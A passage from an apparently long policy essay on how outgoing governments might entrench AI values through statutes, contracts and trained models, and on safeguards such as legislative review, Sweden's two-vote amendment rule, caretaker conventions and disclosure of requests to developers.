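They make a similar point about sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. Everyone accepts these clauses, even though they control the future by stopping later legislators from keeping a law by doing nothing. A lock instead stops later legislators from ending a law by an ordinary vote. They answer the fear that a reckless majority would lock in something terrible by saying that such a majority could already abolish the army or give the treasury to a foreign country.

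Among the critics of this view, John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argued that a statute which stops later legislators from acting works as a constitutional limit, and that only a constitutional amendment can create one. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes their example of a Senate rule against tax increases. Posner and Vermeule answer that an entrenched statute is weaker than an amendment, since it can't give the government new powers or take away constitutional rights. This is true, but such a statute could stop a later Congress from raising taxes just as an amendment could.

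Sterk (2003) objects that Posner and Vermeule's argument never settles whether courts should enforce a lock. They leave this open on purpose, because they think a law can bind legislators even if no judge enforces it. Sterk's objection is stronger in practice, because a new majority that hates a lock will probably ignore it unless somebody can stop them. Sterk also worries that locks would let interest groups keep their gains at the expense of later generations.

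*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003), like other critical replies, argues that formal locks are a different and worse problem than policies that are merely politically hard to reverse. Levinson and Sachs doubt this. They find that both kinds of entrenchment can serve selfish or public-spirited aims, and that neither is generally more harmful. Formal locks are easier to spot, which may justify banning them. But banning only formal locks pushes politicians towards other methods, which can distort policy. For example, a carbon tax might be the better climate policy, but a government that wants its policy to last may prefer tradable pollution permits because companies that own permits will defend the scheme.

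The same could happen with AI. If the ministers in the opening example can't lock their definition of neutrality into a statute, they might choose a supplier because its model would be hard to replace, even if another model was better. An assessor should therefore judge contracts and trained models by how much they constrain the next government, and not treat them as more legitimate because they leave the formal rules unchanged. Levinson and Sachs don't go this far. They leave open whether courts should police both formal and informal entrenchment, partly because judges would struggle to tell the informal kind from ordinary policy.

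Treating an entrenched statute and a gravel path alike doesn't settle how strictly to judge them. Posner and Vermeule use the comparison to defend the statute, but someone could also use it to condemn a path that a government laid only to annoy its successor.

### Four tests

No established test for late AI measures has turned up. The four below are original, though they build on the arguments above.

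1. Role reversal: would the government accept the rule if its rival had written it?
2. Openness: does the rule keep later political choices open, or close them?
3. Support: did anyone outside the outgoing party back it?
4. Reversibility: can a successor undo it if it proves mistaken?

Imagining the roles reversed helps identify rules that look general but favor a government's allies. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions but, as Levinson and Sachs point out, exempted all the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. It is hard to imagine those legislators accepting a law that instead exempted unions that had endorsed a Democrat.

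Ministers can lie about what they would accept if the roles were reversed, or fool themselves, so their record is better evidence. In 2016 Republican senators refused to consider Barack Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court because an election was eight months away, but in 2020 they confirmed Donald Trump's nominee eight days before one. Democrats also switched positions. Republicans said the cases differed because in 2016 the president and the Senate majority came from different parties.

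A government may also refuse the comparison because it thinks, sometimes correctly, that its own rule is based on fact and its rival's would not be. If one party wants chatbots to say that vaccines cause autism and the other wants them to say that vaccines don't, the evidence supports the second party. Role reversal is therefore a poor way to settle questions of fact. It works best on disputes about values and on powers that either side might abuse.

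Openness matters because the objection to late entrenchment is that voters should be able to change course. Levinson and Sachs discuss a similar defence of constitutions, which holds that rules for holding elections and passing laws can leave rival parties on fairly equal terms, whereas a locked policy decides who wins. But they also show that the line between procedure and policy is blurred. The American constitution's ban on slavery closes a political choice, and almost nobody wants it reopened. Procedural rules can also favour particular policies. Federalism, for instance, makes it harder to redistribute money, because people and companies can move to another state.

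A late measure is much less objectionable when it has support from outside the outgoing party, especially from the incoming one. If the winners vote for it, the losers aren't overriding their victory. The German court amendment had such support, unlike the selection of the Polish judges. Law & Liberty's *Lame Duck Lawmaking and Rulemaking* would go further and require a two-thirds vote in both houses for anything Congress does between an election and the new session.

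But large parties can agree to shut out small ones, and an opposition could make every late decision look illegitimate just by voting no. Cross-party support is also hardest to find where a protection is most needed, because a party that plans to abuse public chatbots is unlikely to vote to outlaw the abuse.

Reversibility matters because governments make mistakes, and AI changes quickly enough to turn a sensible rule into a bad one. Levinson and Sachs repeat a critic's example in which a government bans funding for nuclear weapons for ten years, cannot repeal the ban, and then faces a threat that only those weapons could deter. But a promise that anyone can break is worth little. According to Gilbert's *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (2019), stable law lets people rely on it and plan ahead but frustrates democratic majorities.

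A measure's legal form can also mislead about how reversible it is. The American tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to expire in 2010 under sunset clauses. Levinson and Sachs report that the cuts' designers expected them to last, because letting them lapse would anger everyone who was paying less. An expiry date is good evidence of reversibility only if the successor could accept the political consequences of letting the measure expire.

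### Four invented measures

Suppose that a government has lost an election and has eight weeks left. It adopts four measures.

- A statute bans anyone from supplying a model that secretly serves one party, meaning that the supplier has trained or instructed it to favour the party and hidden this from users. The opposition, which is close to a large AI company, votes against it.
- An instruction to schools requires their chatbots to describe the morality of abortion in the words of an official text. Both main parties support it, and several smaller ones object.
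- A statute requires developers to report serious incidents to a regulator within fifteen days. Most of the opposition votes for it.
- A ten-year contract buys a model trained to the outgoing government's specification, with a large payment if a later government leaves early. Only the governing party supports it.

| Measure | Role reversal | Openness | Support | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
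| Ban on secret party models | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Required account of abortion | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Incident reports | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ten-year contract | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Counting passes would be a mistake, because the ban gets three and the account of abortion two, yet the measures are very different. The ban stops whoever is in power from secretly influencing voters. The account of abortion puts one answer to a moral dispute into every classroom, and the two largest parties' agreement on that answer makes this worse for everyone who disagrees with both.

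Role reversal and openness should therefore count most in judging what a rule requires, while support and reversibility matter more in judging whether a government should adopt it so late. The official account of abortion would be objectionable even in a government's first year. Adopting it late makes it only slightly worse, because the new ministers can withdraw it in a week.

The ban on secret party models raises the hardest conflict. A successor that wants such models will repeal the ban if repeal is easy, so the protection fails when people need it. But making repeal nearly impossible lets one party impose an effectively permanent rule that the election winners voted against.

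Posner and Vermeule describe a device that offers a middle course. The National Emergencies Act provides that a later law overrides it only if that law names the act and declares that it does so. If the ban had a similar clause, a simple majority could still repeal it, but couldn't weaken it through vague words in an unrelated bill. This seems a fair amount of protection for a lame-duck government to add. It suits a ban on secrecy particularly well, because a party that has to announce that it is legalising hidden propaganda loses much of the benefit of hiding it.

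The ban passes the role-reversal test only if the government would also accept its rival as the enforcer. A minister who could declare any unwelcome answer "secretly partisan" could use the ban against any developer, so the statute would have to define the hidden training or instructions it prohibits and let suppliers challenge a finding in court. Incident reports carry a smaller risk of the same kind, since a hostile minister could use them to harass companies that supported the other side. The reporting duty is otherwise easy to justify. Its deadline may prove too short, but the next parliament can change it, and the government's departure is not a good reason to make the public wait for the rule.

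How much a ten-year contract for an AI model constrains the new government depends on the exit payment. If the contract costs 20 million a year and the new government leaves after the first year, a payment of 5 million would be a nuisance. If it owed all the remaining 180 million, it would have to pay for the old government's model as well as its own.

A hospital may have good reasons to want the same supplier for ten years, including a lower price, so the length of the contract is not the main problem. If each new government could replace the specification at a modest cost, the contract would pass the tests of role reversal and openness, because the outgoing ministers would be giving their rivals the same power they had used.

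### Whether any rule can be neutral

A sceptic may reply that this assumes a fairness that doesn't exist, because every "neutral" value helps someone. The ban on secret party models hurts whichever party AI companies are friendliest to, and incident reports suit people who already think AI is dangerous.

Levinson and Sachs offer the sceptic a good example from American labour law. They note that stronger unions help Democrats and weaker ones help Republicans, so a court could see almost any change to the law, or even a decision to leave it alone, as partisan entrenchment. Courts have had the same trouble with voting district boundaries. In 2004 four Supreme Court justices concluded that eighteen years of attempts to define an unfair partisan map had achieved virtually nothing.

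The sceptic is right that no rule affects all parties equally. This is a serious objection to any official definition of political balance, including the one in the opening example, and to the required account of abortion. It is a much weaker objection to the ban. Investigators don't have to agree on what a balanced answer would have been to establish that a supplier told a model to praise one party and hid the instruction. People who disagree about abortion can also agree that a ten-year contract with a ruinous exit payment leaves the next government less choice than a one-year contract.

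The tests rest on one political value, that people who lose an argument or an election should get another chance to win. Some movements reject this value, but an outgoing government can't easily do so, because its claim to govern until its last day comes from winning an election whose result its rivals accepted.

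## Safeguards that deter late entrenchment, and what they cost

A government may adopt a late measure it knows is unfair, because the measure would protect its AI values while it is in opposition. In the threshold formula, a lock is worthwhile for the government once its chance of defeat exceeds a threshold, which is 0.43 in the starting case. Safeguards can raise that threshold by making a successor more likely to reverse the locked measure (q₁) or by making the lock harder to build (K). They can also force the government to decide early, while it may still have to live under its own rule. The table uses the same invented numbers as before.

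| Safeguard | What changes | Threshold if L = 100 | Threshold if L = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Reversal becomes cheap | q₁ rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The lock becomes expensive | K rises from 10 to 40 | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Both | Both | Never pays | 1.00 |
| The successor has to confirm the measure | q₁ rises to 0.9, the same as q₀ | Never pays | Never pays |

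Raising q₁ to 0.8 makes the threshold (10 + 20) / (0.1 × 100 + 20), or 1, so a government with any chance of winning has no reason to build the lock. Raising K to 40 instead makes the threshold 60 / 70, or 0.86. That deters a government in a close race but not one that has already lost, because it then gains 50 from the lock and loses only 40 by building it.

Both safeguards weaken as the stakes rise. If ministers put their loss from a reversal at 400, the thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.27, and the higher cost would not deter a party with an even chance of defeat. Using both safeguards brings the threshold back to 1. Confirmation by the successor is the only single safeguard in the table that works at any stakes, because a lock doesn't protect the outgoing party's values if the next government can refuse it.

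### Making reversal cheap

The Congressional Review Act makes American agencies' late rules easier to cancel. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) explains how. An agency must send each new rule to Congress before the rule takes effect. For 60 legislative days, roughly the days on which Congress sits, the Senate can vote to cancel the rule by a simple majority, but the House must also agree and the president must sign. If an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 of these days left in the session, the new Congress gets a fresh 60 days, starting on its 15th day. In an election year, this usually lets the new Congress cancel rules finished from the summer onwards.

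Congress used the Congressional Review Act to repeal one rule before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. In each of those three years, a new president's party also controlled both chambers. The Act rarely works when the president objects. In 2023 and 2024, members of Congress introduced more than 200 resolutions, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, and none became law. Biden vetoed 11, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. The Democratic Congress that meets in January 2027 will have the same problem with any AI rule Trump wants to keep.

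Even a government that controls the presidency and both chambers cancels only some of the rules it dislikes. The Washington Examiner's *Tracking the repeal of Biden regulations through the Congressional Review Act* (2025) reports that Republicans had introduced nearly 75 resolutions by May 2025. Fewer than a third as many became law that year, although some of the 75 may have been duplicates from the two chambers. If the Act raises the chance of reversal from 0.4 to 0.8 when the winners control the presidency and both chambers, and they do so after half of all defeats, the average q₁ is 0.6 and the threshold rises to only 0.60.

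Agencies can avoid the Act by finishing rules early, as Biden's agencies did in April 2024, or by using an instrument it doesn't cover. The Act covers policy statements as well as formal rules, so it would probably apply to a final version of the FTC's statement on state AI laws. It doesn't cover executive orders or contracts, and a memo on how agencies buy AI might fall under its exception for agency management.

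The winners have also stretched the Act. If an agency never sent a document to Congress, GAO can decide that it was a rule, which starts the 60 days. The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (2026) shows that Congress used this route in 2025 to cancel an April 2022 decision on Alaskan land, applying a safeguard against late decisions to one that was more than three years old. Congress also cancelled three permissions for California to set its own vehicle standards, even though GAO had concluded that they were not rules.

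The Act can entrench the winners' preferences too. After Congress cancels a rule, the agency can't issue another in "substantially the same form" unless a new law authorises it. Cancelling the rule takes a simple majority in the Senate, but passing that new law usually takes 60 votes. If Congress cancelled one government's definition of AI neutrality, a later government would usually need more Senate votes to restore it than were needed to cancel it.

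The ban can also block useful provisions that nobody particularly opposed. In 2016 the Federal Communications Commission issued a broad privacy order that included a duty for telecoms companies to report data breaches. Congress cancelled the whole order in 2017. The commission adopted a narrower order on breaches in 2024, and companies sued. A federal appeals court upheld the new order in August 2025 because, compared as a whole with the old one, it was different enough. A dissenting judge thought the ban covered each part of the cancelled order. On that view, if Congress cancelled a late AI rule because of its neutrality test, the ban could also block the rule's incident-reporting requirement for years. Officials who need an urgent safety rule should therefore issue it separately.

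Termination rights do the same for contracts. American agencies can already end most purchases for convenience, so the remaining obstacles are mostly practical. According to Legal 500, GSA's September clause requires suppliers to help the government move its data to another service in open or standard formats, and to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a language model. If the model's developer withdraws it, the supplier must make its best efforts to provide the successor. These terms are too new for anyone to know how well they work when a government leaves a supplier.

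A buyer who wants to keep the supplier but change the model's values needs a right to replace the model specification at an agreed price. An outgoing government can defeat this right by setting the price very high, or by agreeing to a low price that covers changing the text but not retraining the model. The contract should therefore cover retraining and let the buyer test the result. A drawback of this right is that it makes partisan values as easy to add as to remove.

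Suppliers also charge for the risk of losing the work. If a supplier spends 6 million adapting a model to hospitals, it can recover this at 0.6 million a year over ten years. If it fears dismissal after two years, it will want 3 million a year. An exit payment that starts at 6 million and falls by 0.6 million a year would cover the supplier's unrecovered spending without penalising a new government for ending the contract. It would also let ministers sign a useful hospital contract late in their term.

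An expiry date ends a measure without anyone having to repeal it. Suppose that, in the starting case, a four-year lock ends one year into the next term. If its benefits and burdens build up evenly, the government gets a quarter of the protection and bears a quarter of the lost flexibility, and the threshold rises to (10 + 5) / (12.5 + 5), or 0.86. A government can evade the expiry date by creating supporters who will demand renewal, or by training a model that keeps its values after the rule lapses. An expiry date also lets a hostile successor end a fair protection by doing nothing. Expiry dates suit urgent safety rules best. For example, a ban on a model that has been giving dangerous medical advice could start at once and lapse three months after the new government takes office unless that government renews it.

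### Taking away the advantage of timing

A government that has lost an election no longer has to worry about being bound by its own rule. One remedy is to make it decide before it knows who will benefit. Vermeule (2001), in *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law*, calls rules that create this uncertainty "veil rules". The name comes from John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. A blind trust works similarly, because an official who doesn't know which shares she owns can't favour them.

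One of Vermeule's examples is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, which delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election. Members who expect to lose would otherwise have the most reason to vote for a pay rise, but the delay gives them the least, because the money may go to the rivals who replace them.

Delay works less well against AI value commitments than against legislators' pay rises. Members lose interest in a pay rise they won't be there to receive, but a government that entrenches its definition of neutrality wants the definition to apply after it has gone. If a statute takes effect in March and a new government arrives in January, that government has two months to repeal it first, but still needs the votes. Delay helps against contracts and trained models, because the successor can cancel them before the supplier has done much work. For a statute, the new legislature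 also needs the power to refuse the measure.

Sweden requires this for its constitution. Its parliament, the Riksdag, must pass an amendment twice in identical words, with an election between the votes. The Riksdag's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* explains that the gap allows time for reflection. Hans Ekström, a Social Democrat, said in a Riksdag debate that it also lets voters discuss the amendment before the election. A third of the members can also force a referendum on a pending amendment.

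The procedure was tested in 2026. On 20 May the Riksdag voted for an amendment to protect the right to abortion, let the state revoke some dual nationals' Swedish citizenship, and allow limits on criminal associations. In September, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson's centre-right coalition failed to win a majority, and the left-wing opposition leader Magdalena Andersson got the chance to form a government, according to iDNES.cz's *Švédsko změnilo ústavu, zbaví občanství cizince, kteří spáchali zločin*. On 11 November, while Kristersson still led a caretaker government, the new Riksdag passed the amendment by 292 votes to 51.

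An outgoing government's proposal passed the second vote because most of the government's opponents agreed with it. The safeguard should work this way, but the case is weak evidence that it restrains anyone, since the new parliament didn't reject the proposal. A pending amendment that a departing majority wanted and a new majority rejected would be better evidence.

The same vote shows how a government can get around the procedure by bundling provisions. The Left Party and the Greens supported the abortion clause but opposed the changes to citizenship and association, and the government had put all of them in one package. Members couldn't vote on each provision separately, according to Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution*. A departing government could likewise combine its definition of neutrality with a popular ban on secret party chatbots, so that the winners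 would have to accept or reject both. Each provision should therefore require separate confirmation.

Sweden's rules will become stricter on 1 April 2027. The first vote will then need the support of at least half of all members and the second two-thirds, according to the Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändringar om stärkt skydd för demokratin* (2026). The first vote will also normally have to take place at least four months before election day. Under that rule, the vote of 20 May would have come a week too late for the election on 13 September.

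A deadline of this kind forces the government to decide earlier, when p, its chance of defeat, is lower. When K is 40, a government builds the lock only if p is above 0.86. It would therefore build the lock after losing, but not four months earlier, when p is 0.5. The deadline has no effect in the original starting case, where the threshold is below 0.5, so it needs to be combined with another safeguard.

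The new Swedish rule is itself a form of entrenchment, since just over a third of the members will be able to block any amendment. But the rule passed with more than the two-thirds majority it will require. *Sweden Locks In Democratic Safeguards* (Teige, 2026) reports that the second vote was 284 to 61, well above the two-thirds threshold of 233. That vote also took place while nobody knew who would form the next government. The nationalist Sweden Democrats objected to the rule in committee, and an earlier attempt to force a referendum on it had failed by 257 votes to 70.

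Having to wait for an election can hold up urgent changes. In November the Riksdag also gave final approval to amendments on war and severe crises, which it had first passed in the previous electoral period. If a crisis had come before the second vote, parliament and the government would have had to manage without them. Sweden's ordinary laws don't need two votes, which keeps urgent legislation possible but leaves most AI policy outside the safeguard. A Swedish government could put a neutrality rule into a statute or a contract without a second vote.

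Vermeule identifies another drawback of veil rules. Politicians who can't benefit from a decision may not bother to make it, so the rules reduce useful as well as selfish activity. He describes a rule delaying all ordinary legislation as "obviously fanciful". A narrower rule for statutes that set contested AI values seems easier to defend, because those statutes are rarely urgent.

Vermeule also doubts that the risk of ending up on the wrong side of a durable rule leads politicians to write it fairly, though a departing government might use that argument to defend such a rule. Politicians who care mostly about the next few years will take the early benefit. They may also expect their rivals to reinterpret the rule later, in which case holding back now gains them nothing. This is a reason to agree on safeguards early in a term, when both parties can imagine being the one that leaves.

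### Making late measures expensive

Under caretaker conventions, governments face a political penalty for late commitments. In Australia the restraint starts when the governor-general dissolves the House of Representatives and lasts until the result is clear or a new government takes office. During that time ministers avoid important appointments, large contracts and major policy decisions that would bind a successor. If something can't wait, they can consult the opposition, appoint someone temporarily or sign a contract with a right to cancel.

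Under official guidance, British ministers should postpone decisions that a new government might disagree with, unless the delay would harm the national interest or waste public money. The restraint continues if an election produces no clear winner. Three days after the 2010 election, the Labour chancellor Alistair Darling consulted his Conservative and Liberal Democrat counterparts before he agreed to a European rescue fund. A government could consult other parties in the same way before adopting an urgent AI safety rule.

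Courts don't enforce these conventions, so they depend on ministers who care about their reputations and officials who are willing to object. No study found so far measures how many late decisions they prevent. If the bad publicity from breaking a convention raised K from 10 to 20, the threshold would rise only from 0.43 to 0.57.

A government can also act just before the caretaker period starts. In September 2014, about two months before an election, the state government of Victoria, Australia, signed a contract for the East West Link, a motorway in Melbourne. The Labor opposition had said it would not honour the contract, so the government gave the builders a letter promising compensation even if a court found the contract invalid. Labor won and cancelled the project anyway. The settlement alone cost taxpayers about A$339 million, and the state's auditor-general later put the total cost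 of the abandoned project above A$1.1 billion. A convention that began six months before a scheduled election would have covered the contract, but it would also have put ordinary projects on hold for those six months.

A cross-party approval rule makes the government win support from people who may want something different. The Senate's 60-vote requirement already has this effect on most American statutes, and no party has yet passed its own AI values under it. A government can evade such a rule by winning over a small ally that belongs to the opposition in name only, or by choosing an instrument that needs no vote. If an ordinary statute imposes the rule, the same majority can also suspend it in the bill it wants to pass. The rule would be stronger if it were in a constitution, or if an auditor could enforce it by refusing to release money.

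The approval rule would also have blocked the hypothetical ban on secret party models. An exception for urgent safety rules would not help, because the ban isn't especially urgent. A better exception would cover protections that the next legislature can repeal openly by a simple majority.

A disclosure rule would require officials to record any request to a developer to change what a model says, refuses or treats as true, and to publish it within a few days. The rule would have to cover phone calls and threats to stop buying, as well as contract terms. It would raise K by exposing the government to criticism, and q₁ by showing the successor where to look.

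The effect on q₁ could be large. In the earlier example of a value trained into a model, better detection raised the chance of reversal from 35 to 63 percent. If disclosure did the same and the other numbers stayed as in the starting case, the threshold would rise from 0.40 to 0.64. But at L = 400, the threshold with disclosure would be only 0.23.

Evidence that disclosure restrains officials is lacking for AI, but disputes over social media suggest why a formal duty to disclose would matter. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts. Much of the correspondence became public only because they had sued, and the Supreme Court then held that they lacked standing. Officials can still avoid a register of requests by hinting instead of asking, or by having a friendly donor ask for them. A developer that hopes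 for government contracts may also change its model without being asked.

Disclosure blocks very few good late actions, because officials can still make a request and explain it. Some instructions must stay secret for a time, such as a warning that a model has been revealing how to make a weapon. Officials could show these to a committee that includes the opposition, and publish them once the developer has fixed the problem.

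If a developer publishes its model specification and keeps dated versions public, anyone can see, for example, that the section on gun control changed three weeks before an election, and ask why. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published a specification since May 2024. But Bhatia and colleagues found that training data can shift a model's answers without any change to the specification, and a government may use a special version of the model with its own unpublished specification. Developers should therefore publish the specifications for government versions too, and independent testers should check whether the models follow their specifications.

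Peterson argues that designers should also judge safeguards by how easily a future insider could learn to exploit them. Outside scrutiny depends on journalists, companies or citizens noticing a problem and alerting the institutions that can act, which political scientists call fire alarms. These outsiders need to see the instructions and the test results, but nobody needs the exact test questions in advance. Testers could change the questions each time and record every failed attempt, so that others can see if an official keeps resubmitting a biased model until it passes.

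### Matching the safeguard to the instrument

An assessor can choose a safeguard in four steps.

1. List everything that would outlast the government, including contracts, training data and models as well as legal texts.
2. For each item, find out what a successor that dislikes it would need to undo it, and how long that would take.
3. Apply a safeguard to the item that is hardest to undo, even if it looks like a technical detail.
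4. If there is an urgent danger, separate the part that deals with it and let that part go ahead.

| Late measure | Most suitable safeguard | What should still go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, memo or class deviation | Publication | Almost anything, since a successor can withdraw it |
| Agency rule | Quick review by the new legislature | An urgent safety rule, issued separately |
| Statute | Cross-party support or confirmation after the election | A temporary safety law |
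| Long contract | A right to leave or change the specification at cost | Renewals that keep services running |
| Appointment | An acting appointee until the new government decides | Filling a post that can't stay empty |
| Technical standard | A right to stop requiring it in contracts | Corrections to faulty safety tests |
| Values trained into a model | Disclosure, independent tests and a saved earlier version | Repairs to dangerous behaviour |
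| Publication or deletion of model weights | No action until the new government agrees | Supervised access for researchers |

If a government entrenches its values through both a statute and a trained model, more than one safeguard is needed. A vote by the new parliament could deal with the statute, but the contract would also have to include a right to retrain the model, and the supplier would have to keep the earlier version.

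Publishing model weights needs stricter treatment because a successor can't recall the copies. If q₁ is only 0.1, the threshold is 0.30 in the starting case. Raising K to 40 increases it to 0.60, but with L at 400 it falls to 0.18, so a determined government would accept the criticism and publish. A rule that makes reversal easier would not help either.

The safeguard has to work before the model is released. A developer or an independent body could hold the weights and publish them only if both the outgoing and incoming governments consent. Waiting usually does little harm, because the new government can publish the model in February if there was a good reason to publish it in December. If researchers need the model sooner to study a danger, they can use it on secure computers without receiving a copy. The new government might refuse to publish a model that the public ought to have, but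 a later government could still release it.

GSA's clause requires suppliers to delete custom versions of a model and their fine-tuned weights when a contract closes, unless the contracting officer instructs otherwise in writing. This stops an old government's model from staying in a supplier's system, but it could also let departing officials end a contract and destroy the best evidence of what they had asked the supplier to train. During a handover, the contracting officer should order the supplier to keep one sealed copy until the new government has examined it.
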